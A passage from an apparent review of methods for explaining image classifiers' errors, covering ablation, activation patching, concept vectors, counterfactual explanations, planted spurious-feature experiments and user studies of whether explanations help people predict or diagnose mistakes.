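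Two controls would help separate these effects. Pasting in a white tent of the same size would show whether the error requires an igloo or just a pale, rounded shape. Researchers could also paste in the igloo but hold the chosen filter at its original activation. If the network still output "clean room", the error would not depend on that filter.

### Generating the missing features

Pasting leaves visible edges and puts objects in strange places. Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Their method produces a new version of a photograph that the classifier should assign to a different class:

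1. Choose the new class. By default, the program finds the reference image that the classifier represents most similarly among those with a different output, and uses that output.
2. In one layer, find the filters with the largest gradients for the new class, for example the top 20.
3. Use the classifier's gradient to guide the image generator, but only through these filters and, optionally, only at the positions where each gradient is large.

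In one example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a brambling, a finch with an orange breast, as a junco, a mostly grey bird. To get the output "brambling", the method made the breast orange, the head more grey-blue and the feather pattern slightly different. The head and beak also became less like a junco's. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that this bird is a rare case that lacks features the network needs, and recommend adapting the dataset or the network.

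This kind of explanation can show the effect of a missing response. But several features changed together, so the example does not show whether an orange chest alone would have been enough. People named the features by looking at pictures, rather than by using an automatic labelling method. The image generator has also learned what bramblings look like, so some of the visible changes may reflect its training rather than the classifier's.

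In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guidance through 20 filters produced the intended class for 82 per cent of images with VGG-16 and 85 per cent with ResNet-18. With ten filters, the success rate was still above 75 per cent. An earlier method that used all the filters reached 96 per cent with both networks when it chose the new class in the same way.

Part of this success may not come from the chosen filters. Motzkus and colleagues removed the restriction to those filters for the last 50 steps of generation. They report that this did not visibly change the images' content but increased the share of images that the classifier assigned to the new class. Some of the classifier's outputs may therefore have changed because of invisible details, as with adversarial images. The researchers consider this unlikely because the image generator would also have to reproduce such details.

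Motzkus and colleagues also checked whether the chosen filters' contributions had changed. These contributions changed much more than those of randomly chosen filters, but they were not always the ones that changed most. The researchers attribute this to several filters encoding similar features.

### Choosing a replacement value

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the filter's activation. In the horse example, the output changes from "zebra" to "horse" once the "striped" filter's activation falls below 1.0. Suppose the filter's average activation is 1.5 over all photographs and 0.5 over photographs of horses. Replacing its activation with zero or the average for horses corrects the error, but replacing it with the overall average does not. The average for horses is probably the most useful choice here, because it shows what the output would have been if the filter had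 responded to this horse as it usually does to horses.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the network. Zero is less unusual in convolutional networks with ReLUs, where filters often output it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that, in networks trained on small photographs, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. One possible reason is that filters more often give no response at all than a weak response everywhere.

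Even a common value can be unnatural alongside the other activations. A network may never have been given a photograph that activates every filter for a zebra's body but none for stripes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the loss of the original information from the harm done by a misleading replacement, which it calls spoofing. One remedy is to use the constant that least reduces the network's overall performance. Another is to train the network to accept a neutral value that means a part has stopped working.

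Researchers can also copy activations from a second image, a technique called activation patching. Two studies of vision transformers use it:

- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) copied activations for one object from a picture of two objects into the network's run on a picture of one. With activations from the middle layers, the network's count changed from one to two, although the second picture still showed only one object.
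- *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tests whether a small part of a network is enough for a task by replacing the contributions of everything else with those from a corrupted version of the image, then measuring accuracy.

The same approach would work for the horse. Researchers could photograph it in even light, record the activation of the "striped" filter, and copy that activation into the network's run on the misclassified photograph. The replacement activation would then come from a real image of the same animal.

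Painting over part of a photograph causes a similar problem, because the network also responds to the paint. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) addresses this in convolutional networks by setting the internal values for the hidden area to zero throughout the network. This could replace painting out the shadow, but it would also hide the part of the horse under the shadow.

### Redundant filters and matched controls

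Switching off one filter can make a concept seem less important than it is. Suppose "zebra" beats "horse" by 3 points for the horse photograph, and two "striped" filters each add 2 points to that lead. Switching off either filter alone leaves "zebra" ahead by 1, so testing them separately would suggest that stripes did not decide the outcome. Switching off both puts "horse" ahead by 1. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five filters most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

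If the missing filter is in an earlier layer, the rest of the network may also compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where some layers partly make up for the loss of another. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network did not use the filter.

Conversely, an ablation can have a large effect simply because it disrupts the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a control for this in a recent vision model, comparing the effect of switching off a part with that of random disturbances of the same size in the same place. For a filter, this would mean changing other activations in the layer by the same total amount.

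The 2026 study *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* compared targeted and random removal of filters in a convolutional network. It used one photograph of a Birman cat to rank filters by how strongly the image patterns reconstructed from them were concentrated on the tail. It then removed filters in ranked, reverse or random order for every test photograph of the breed. With 70 per cent of the filters removed, the probability of the correct class was 0.61 when the tail filters went first, 0.88 when they went last and 0.83 when the order was random. The tail filters mattered more than others, but the network could still usually recognise the cat without them.

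### Effects that do not confirm the label

An ablation can show that a filter matters even if its label is wrong. Suppose Zhou and his co-authors' "bed" filter actually detects pillows. Removing it would still hurt recognition of the same classes, because bedrooms and youth hostels usually contain both beds and pillows. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a transformer. Five attention heads (components that relate parts of the input to each other) had larger effects on a task than matched controls did, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was not robust.

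To test the label, researchers have to separate concepts that usually occur together. Photographs of bare mattresses and of pillows on sofas would help distinguish a bed filter from a pillow filter. In the horse photograph, they could lighten the bands of shadow and leave the fence unchanged, then do the reverse, and record the "striped" filter's activation each time. If lightening the shadow weakens the response and changes the output to "horse", they could restore the filter's original activation while keeping the shadow light. If the output returned to "zebra", that would show that the filter's response to the shadow was enough to cause the error.

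## Experiments with a known, planted fault

Researchers rarely know why a network misclassified an ordinary photograph, so they usually cannot check an explanation against the true cause. To work with a known cause, they can plant a fault by training a network on images in which a spurious feature accompanies one class. They then check whether the explanations of the network's errors name that feature. For example, they could add dark bars to every training photograph of a zebra but to none of a horse, then test the network on photographs of horses with dark bars added.

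The network may not use the planted feature, so researchers must first check that the feature affects its predictions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the feature to images that the network has not assigned to the class linked with that feature. They count the network as faulty if it then assigns more than 85 per cent of these images to that class, and as normal if it assigns fewer than 10 per cent.

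### Concept vectors

Several of these experiments use concept vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced along with a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Labelling starts from a filter and looks for a word that fits it. TCAV starts from a word and looks for a matching direction across all the filters of a layer:

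1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector $v$.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move in the direction of $v$.

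If $a$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$, this last quantity, the sensitivity, is

$$S(x) = \nabla s_{\text{zebra}}(a)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In the three-filter example, suppose the vector for "striped" is 0.8 for the "striped" filter, 0 for "horse body" and 0.6 for "grass", perhaps because many of the striped objects were outdoors. The sensitivity of the "zebra" score is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and that of the "horse" score is −0.02. A single filter is the special case in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Like the learned combinations in Net2Vec, a concept vector can capture a concept that no single filter represents, but someone has to choose the concept first.

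The sensitivity measures how more stripes would change the score, not whether the photograph contains any. If a network ends in an average and a weighted sum, the sensitivity at its last convolutional layer does not depend on the photograph, because the gradient consists of fixed weights. TCAV therefore describes a class in general and cannot explain a particular error.

A linear classifier produces a vector even when the "concept" is another random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra". Among the textures that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

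Kim and her co-authors tested TCAV on a planted fault. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned to use. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even when every training caption was correct. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed these differences. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

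This result depends on the vectors representing the right concepts, which is easier to ensure for captions than for most objects. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier to recognise horses from ResNet-50's activations, then collected its false positives, the pictures without horses that it had wrongly accepted. They trained a second classifier to separate these from other pictures without horses. It recognised horses nearly as well as the first, although its training images contained none. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 for ordinary ones and 50 for guessing.

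The two vectors for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and his co-authors conclude that much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious features. This may be a little too strong, because a cow mistaken for a horse shares real features with horses, such as body shape. But high accuracy does not prove that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

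### Searching for a change that corrects the error

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses concept vectors to explain individual errors. The method searches for a few changes in concepts that would make the network output the true class. It changes the activations in the second-to-last layer, not the photograph.

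They started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on 100 images with the concept and 100 without, and kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on new images. That threshold is low, given that classifiers trained without the target concept in *Probing the Probes* averaged 74 per cent, although on a different network.

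Let $v_i$ be the vector for concept $i$, and $d_i$ the largest distance by which any training image lies on the concept's side of the classifier's boundary. The method gives each concept a score $w_i$, chosen to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{true}}\Big(a + \sum_i w_i\,d_i\,v_i\Big) + \alpha\sum_i |w_i| + \beta\,\lVert w\rVert_2$$

The first term falls as the probability of the true class rises. The second pushes most scores to zero, so the explanation contains few concepts, and the third discourages large scores. Abid and his co-authors set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.01. Because the method balances these aims, it may not find the smallest set of changes, or even change the output.

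The scores also have limits, which are meant to keep the changes realistic. Let $m_i$ be the photograph's own distance from the boundary, positive if the classifier finds the concept and negative if it does not. The upper limit is

$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > 0 \\ (d_i - m_i)/d_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method therefore cannot add a concept that is already present, or add more of it than the strongest training image shows. If $d_i$ is 4 and $m_i$ is −1, the score can be at most 1.25. A corresponding lower limit prevents the method from removing a concept that is absent. (The published lower limit divides by the smallest distance, which would normally be negative, and so comes out positive. This is presumably a misprint.)

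The program finds the scores by repeating two steps until the scores settle. It adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the total, then moves any score outside its limits to the nearest limit.

For the invented horse, moving 3.5 units backwards along the "striped" vector would lower the lead of "zebra" by 3.5 × 0.86 = 3.01, just enough to put "horse" ahead. If $d_i$ is 5, this move gives "striped" a score of −0.7. It also lowers the activation of the "grass" filter from 2 to −0.1, which is impossible after a ReLU. The limits apply to concepts, not to filters, so the corrected activations may not correspond to any real photograph.

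In Abid and colleagues' opening example, which is almost the reverse of the misclassified horse, a network classified a zebra as an African hunting dog. Their method gave "stripes" a large positive score and "polka dots" and "dog" negative ones. They say that the network made the mistake because the stripes were faint. With their usual settings, "stripes" can get a positive score only if the concept classifier finds no stripes in the photograph, so the stripes were apparently too faint for it to detect. The score shows that adding stripes would help correct the output, but not that their faintness caused the error. Darkening the stripes in the photograph would help test that.

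### Twenty planted correlations

To test the method, Abid and his co-authors trained 20 networks to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each network's training images, one class always appeared with a particular object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They then explained up to 50 errors per network, using photographs of that class without the planted feature. An explanation was successful if the feature was among its top three concepts:

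| Method | Planted feature in the top three | Average of the median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% | 1.9 |
| The same, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.6 |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a network without the fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Sensitivity, as in TCAV | 0.3% | 76.5 |

The method needed only one misclassified photograph each time. It named snow for every misclassified dog in the snow experiment, but named grass for only 70 per cent and sand for only 76 per cent in the corresponding experiments. It also worked in most experiments when only about a fifth of the class's training images contained the planted feature.

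The comparison with other methods is less conclusive. The published code for CoCoX did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version and changed parts of it. They also note that sensitivity was never meant to explain individual images. The version of their method that tests one concept at a time did almost as well as the full method, although it differs from sensitivity mainly in taking a large step, scaled to each concept, instead of a tiny one.

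The faults were also relatively easy to find. Abid and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, so each fault lay in the weights directly above the activations that the method changes. A network that learned a spurious feature throughout its layers might be harder to explain.

A planted fault also may not cause every error. The network trained on elephants with buildings correctly classified 82 per cent of elephants with buildings and 72 per cent of those without. The missing building therefore accounted for only about 10 percentage points of the 28 per cent error rate, and many of the errors would probably have happened anyway. But the method named buildings for every error. Adding a building would probably have helped the network in each case, just as adding a mane might help it recognise a horse that it had misclassified because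 of a shadow. For dogs, accuracy was 76 per cent with snow and 12 per cent without, so the missing snow probably caused most of the errors on dogs without snow.

The control network's training images had no planted link between birds and water, but the method still put water in the top three for 66 per cent of the misclassified birds. (The published figures for the separate experiments average closer to 7 per cent than to the 4 per cent in the table.) Water would therefore be weak evidence of a planted fault when a bird is misclassified. The control network never produced snow, so snow would be strong evidence of a planted fault when a dog is misclassified.

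### Two medical applications

Abid and his co-authors also applied the method to medical images, where the faults were natural. One network classified skin photographs into 114 conditions and was right only 20 per cent of the time. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training set had 259 images of the lightest skin types but only 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and "dark skin type" was among the three most negative concepts for 23 of them. For other photographs, the method attributed the errors to blur, skin hair or too little zoom, and a dermatologist considered these explanations plausible.

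The other network was trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using frontal views from one hospital. The researchers selected 150 misclassified side views from another hospital. "Lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150.

Both results agree with known gaps in the training data, but they are weaker evidence than the planted faults. Nobody knows how many of the 150 X-rays the network would still have misclassified if they had been taken from the front. The researchers had added "dark skin type" and "lateral view" to the list of concepts specifically for these tests. The skin explanations sometimes included "water" and "ashcan", probably because those vectors resemble skin textures that the list had no word for.

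### Finding and switching off text filters

A planted fault can also test the labels of single filters. Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN, their method for captioning filters, this way in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 photographs each, after writing the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. Every test photograph had a class name chosen at random, so the name was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent of photographs without misleading text.

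MILAN's captions for 300 of the 1,024 filters included "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers switched off each of these filters on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images. They then switched the filters off one after another, without turning any back on, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least. With 13 filters off, accuracy on the misleading photographs rose by 4.9 percentage points, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost on those photographs. When they ranked all the filters the same way without using the captions, the improvement was less than 1 point.

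This is unusually direct evidence that labels can help to correct errors, because the researchers knew what the fault was and chose the filters by their labels. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used misleading photographs to decide how many filters to switch off. When they made that decision without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points. The experiment also tested the labels only as a group, so some of the 300 could be wrong, and it did not check which filters caused the error on any particular photograph.

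### When the tester does not know the fault

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted, so they included snow in the list of concepts and searched MILAN's captions for words about text. Someone who receives a network from elsewhere would not know which fault to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues studied that situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, each linked to one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they linked the tag to children before puberty. They examined the faulty networks with heatmaps, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

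TCAV could detect that a network relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for them as concepts, but it struggled with blur even when they tested for blur directly. To imitate someone who does not suspect a fault, they gave TCAV only medical concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist. Its scores for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. This does not prove that the scores were identical, but they would not have alerted a radiologist to the tag. Heatmaps also had the opposite problem, often highlighting the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

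In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious features. For a faulty classifier, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Among people who saw TCAV explanations, the median was 2 with the warning and 3 without it. TCAV made unwarned people more cautious, but only the warned TCAV group rejected the classifier.

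These findings are compatible with the success of conceptual counterfactuals, because both methods can name only concepts on their lists. Abid and colleagues demonstrated this by removing each planted feature from the list and repeating the test. These were the new top concepts in four of the experiments:

| Planted feature | Top five concepts without it |
|---|---|
| dogs with beds | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
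| dogs with snow | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| cats with mirrors | inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |
| cats with grass | tree, mouth, field, path, blind |

They say that the new concepts hint at the missing one in almost every experiment. Sofas and bedclothes suggest a bed, and a bathtub might suggest a bathroom mirror to someone who is already thinking of mirrors. But a person who saw "mountain", "car" and "minibike" would probably look for a problem with roads before thinking of snow. For the horse in slatted shadow, a list without "striped" might produce "fence" or "zebra crossing", and the reader could not tell that a better word was missing.

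Free-text filter labels may have an advantage here, because nobody has to suggest the concept first. Nearly a third of the captions for Hernandez and colleagues' network mention text, so a person browsing them might well become suspicious. However, the researchers searched for mentions of text themselves. A better test would give people the captions of several networks, some faulty and some normal, and ask them to identify the faults without knowing what was planted.

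Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of several planted features, using simple computer-generated images. They then trained a separate program to tell from an explanation whether the network was faulty. For one set of images, its accuracy on new networks was between 71 and 74 per cent with concept-based explanations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The explanations therefore contain some information about the fault, though often in a form people cannot see. But the program had learned from many labelled examples of the same fault, so it did not have to find an unfamiliar one.

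### Letting a program suggest the concepts

More recently, researchers have tried to remove the need for a list. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave the task to a language model that proposes a fault, generates or edits images to test it, and tries again if the results do not fit. The system, called SAIA, examines only the network's inputs and outputs, not its filters.

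Li and her co-authors tested SAIA on 130 artificial models. Each combines an object detector with a second program that checks for a planted condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the condition is absent. The fault is therefore known exactly, but it was programmed in rather than learned from biased images, so finding it may be easier or harder than in a real classifier.

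SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from MAIA, a similar system that does not check its conclusions, or from a MILAN-style method. SAIA had a modest lead when GPT-4 judged which description of a strong planted fault was closer to the truth, winning about 60 per cent of comparisons with each alternative. When a model required two conditions together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in 80 per cent of cases. When either condition was enough, it found both in only 20 per cent, probably because it stopped searching after finding one. SAIA could in the same way misdiagnose an error that has several possible causes.

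Some recent methods look for natural faults instead. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for spurious features without human annotation, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports spurious features such as water in pictures of ships. These features are plausible, but without a planted fault there is no known answer to check them against. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

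Even without a fixed list, SAIA can find only faults that its language model generates tests for. Its descriptions were less accurate for models that responded in unexpected ways, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when men wore the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases limit the explanations it generates. Slatted shadow on a horse could be hard to identify as a cause for the same reason, since a language model asked about zebras will probably test stripes on animals long before it tests shadows from a fence.

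## Whether labels help people understand errors

An explanation of an error can be true without helping the reader. To test whether it helps, researchers give people a task with a right answer, such as predicting whether a network will recognise a photograph, guessing which wrong class it chose, or finding a fault in its training. Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier, but it doesn't show whether the explanation helps them. Guo and Farrell, for example, asked people to choose between sentences and heatmaps, but not to predict the network's output.

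### Predicting which zebras a network will recognise

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested explanations based on concept vectors, including one for "striped". They combined TCAV, which describes a class in general, with Integrated Gradients to get a score for each concept in a single photograph. If $a$ is the list of activations for the photograph, $a'$ the list for a baseline such as a white image, $v$ the concept vector and $p$ the probability of "zebra", the score is

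$$\big[(a-a')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla p\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v\;dt$$

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the photograph contains than the baseline does. The integral is the average sensitivity of the zebra probability to that concept along the path between the baseline and the photograph.

The participants were 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. For each of 40 photographs from the internet, they said whether they would call it a zebra and whether they expected the network, a version of Inception, to do so. Everyone saw some training photographs and three examples of the network's predictions, including a zebra it had missed, and was told that it recognised 92 per cent of a set of zebra photographs. Twenty-seven people got no explanations. Another 28 saw a chart of how much six concepts, such as "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape", generally mattered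 for zebras. The remaining 23 saw the chart and the scores for each photograph.

Schrouff and colleagues took the participants' own answers as the true class if at least 80 per cent agreed. This left ten difficult photographs without a true class, and 11 that the network had misclassified. The table gives the share of the network's outputs that people predicted correctly, with what appear to be standard deviations across participants:

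| Photographs | No explanation | General chart | Chart and scores for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% ± 6 | 65% ± 7 | 82% ± 9 |
| Network right | 66% ± 12 | 66% ± 10 | 84% ± 12 |
| Difficult | 65% ± 11 | 58% ± 11 | 72% ± 9 |
| Network wrong | 68% ± 14 | 68% ± 12 | 74% ± 11 |

(The 69 per cent in the first row is higher than all three figures below it, so there is evidently a small mistake in the published numbers.)

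The scores for individual photographs clearly helped overall, but mostly when the network was right. The improvement on its errors was 6 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a photograph out of 11, and was not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviations, runs from −1 to +13 points. The study therefore neither shows that concepts help people foresee errors nor rules out a moderate benefit. Some of the 11 may not be errors, because people consistently failed to recognise certain zebras, including one with polka dots.

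The overall improvement may also owe little to the words. Schrouff and colleagues show that for the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline for which $p$ is 0.5, the score simplifies to

$$\cos^2\theta\,(p-0.5)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the concept vector and the class weights. No concept can then have a negative score if the network outputs "zebra", or a positive one if it does not, so a participant could read the prediction off the chart without knowing what the concepts were. The formula does not apply exactly to the network in the user study, which had 1,000 classes, but its scores also depended on the zebra probability. For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which the network did not call a zebra, every score was about zero. Participants cannot have relied on this clue alone, or they would have done better on the errors. Some of them wondered whether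 scores near zero meant "not a zebra" or just that the list lacked the right concept, and Schrouff and colleagues think this doubt probably explains the small improvement there.

### Guessing the wrong class

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) used only misclassified photographs. They told crowd workers the correct class and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps made by three methods.

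The heatmaps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without heatmaps and 73 per cent with them, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and kept the workers separate. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred such experiments. Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the likely reason for the error:

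| Likely reason for the error | Photographs | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The background suggests another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The dataset's label is wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

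Objects that resemble another class account for nearly all of the overall drop. These errors were easy to guess because the other four options were random ImageNet classes. Someone choosing between "zebra", "teapot", "canoe", "violin" and "bookcase" for a horse in striped shadow will pick "zebra" without any help, and a heatmap that blacks out most of the horse can only hinder them. The task would be harder, and would reveal more about people's understanding of the network, if the other options were the classes with the next highest scores.

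The small gains for parts of objects and for pictures with several objects were not statistically significant, though a heatmap would plausibly help most when the question is where the network found its evidence. Shen and Huang suggest that heatmaps may be a poor format, or may work badly when the classifier fails. Their result may not hold for every heatmap, because Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found in experiments with 1,150 people that the usefulness of such maps varied widely between three practical scenarios.

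### Tests of words and concepts since 2025

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied networks that first detect a short list of named concepts and then calculate the class from those concepts alone. The concepts in the explanation therefore determine the output, whereas those named in filter labels may not. Each of the 705 participants classified ten items, and for those who received help from a network, two of its ten predictions were wrong.

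In the first of two studies, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. Overall accuracy was 76 per cent without help, 81 per cent with the network's prediction and 83 per cent with the prediction and its concepts. For emails that the network misclassified, people were right 68 per cent of the time if they saw the concepts and 55 per cent if they saw only the prediction. This is the best recent evidence that concepts help people catch errors, but the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the misclassified emails came from a pool of six.

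In the second study, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and changed them to see how the prediction responded. For the misclassified horse, this suggests that letting someone switch "striped" off and watch the output may teach them more than telling them that the network detected stripes.

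Ordinary text explanations seem to help less with errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 per cent overrode it without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If such advice were right 80 per cent of the time, the explanations would raise people's overall accuracy from about 64 to 67 per cent, because people would agree more often with a system that is usually right. Higher overall accuracy is therefore not evidence that people can recognise errors.

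Other recent studies measure related skills:

- Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept in a photograph with one of five candidate explanations. They were right 72 per cent of the time with the new method and 58 and 34 per cent with two older ones. People need to recognise a concept before they can use it, but the test did not involve errors.
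- *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark the concepts that a classifier should not rely on. The researchers had added some likely culprits to the list of written concepts, which makes the task easier than finding a fault that nobody has named.
- *Believing without Seeing* (2025) asked people to judge from a written explanation whether a model's answer about a picture was correct. On one set of questions, adding a score for the explanation's quality made them 11.1 per cent more accurate and reduced over-reliance on the model by 15.4 per cent.

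None of these studies used labels of single filters. The closest is an earlier study, *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024), which used MILAN to label the ten most relevant filters for each prediction of a ResNet-18 and GPT-4 to turn the labels into a short text. Annotators read the text and chose up to five filters from a labelled list. Switching those filters off changed the prediction in 66 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent when annotators had read texts from two methods that do not use filters.

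This tests performance, but the test is fairly easy because the text repeats the labels of the most relevant filters. Annotators could succeed by matching words, even if the labels were wrong. Wojciechowski and colleagues also do not report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Nobody appears to have tested whether labels of single filters help people predict or diagnose a network's errors.

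### When an error looks reasonable

People treat a sensible-sounding explanation as evidence that the network is good. Suppose someone reads that the network classified the horse as a zebra because it detected stripes. They look at the photograph, see the bands of shadow and decide that the mistake is understandable. They may now trust the network more than before, although it may fail on every horse beside a slatted fence. If the explanation had been grass instead, they would probably have become suspicious. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image classification experiment in which people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the system's accuracy, compared with people who saw plausible ones.

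In the *HIVE* (2021) experiments, which had 50 participants each, people generally believed a prediction was correct once they had an explanation for it. A review, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), describes a study in which people dealt best with an AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least. An explanation that is pleasant to read may give people less reason to check the picture themselves. Explanations can also lower trust. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, concept explanations that named the planted fault made people less willing to recommend the classifier.

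How researchers write explanations can add to the problem, as with the instructions for LLEXICORP. Wojciechowski and colleagues went further and instructed GPT-4 to leave out labels that did not fit the predicted class and never mention doing so. For a photograph classified as "volcano", one label described a gusher of water, which the text made sound sensible with the claim that it "could be interpreted as lava".

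People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, had 33 people rate a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained its decisions with similar pictures. They gave lower ratings when the pictures showed different activities in the same position relative to the tracks than when the pictures showed the same activity, although position mattered more for danger. In a related experiment, *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether the explanations suggested that an AI had used the background, so they could easily miss a spurious feature.

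Studies can separate liking an explanation from judging accurately by recording both for every answer. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) did this with 32 people who judged whether predictions about defects in product photographs were correct. It counts an explanation as misleading if someone finds it helpful but misjudges the prediction. This happened in 3.1 per cent of responses for the study's own concept-based method, a lower share than for the methods it was compared with.

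### What a decisive study would compare

A study of filter labels would need at least four groups, all of which see the same photographs, about half of them misclassified:

| Group | What people see besides the photograph |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | the filters with the largest terms in the score gap, with their tested labels |
| Shuffled labels | the same filters and numbers, with labels taken at random from other filters |
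| Heatmap | where the evidence for the leading class lies |
| No explanation | nothing |

The shuffled labels are the most important control. If people do equally well with correct and shuffled labels, and better than with no explanation, they must be benefiting from the numbers rather than the words. That result would settle the doubt about the zebra study. If people do better with correct labels than with shuffled ones, but no better than with heatmaps, the words give them useful information, but no more than a picture does.

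Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, show that researchers can run such a comparison. They had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, using highlights that overlapped the true evidence by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. People predicted less accurately at 70 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. A few wrong labels might therefore make little difference, so shuffling all the labels would give the clearest contrast.

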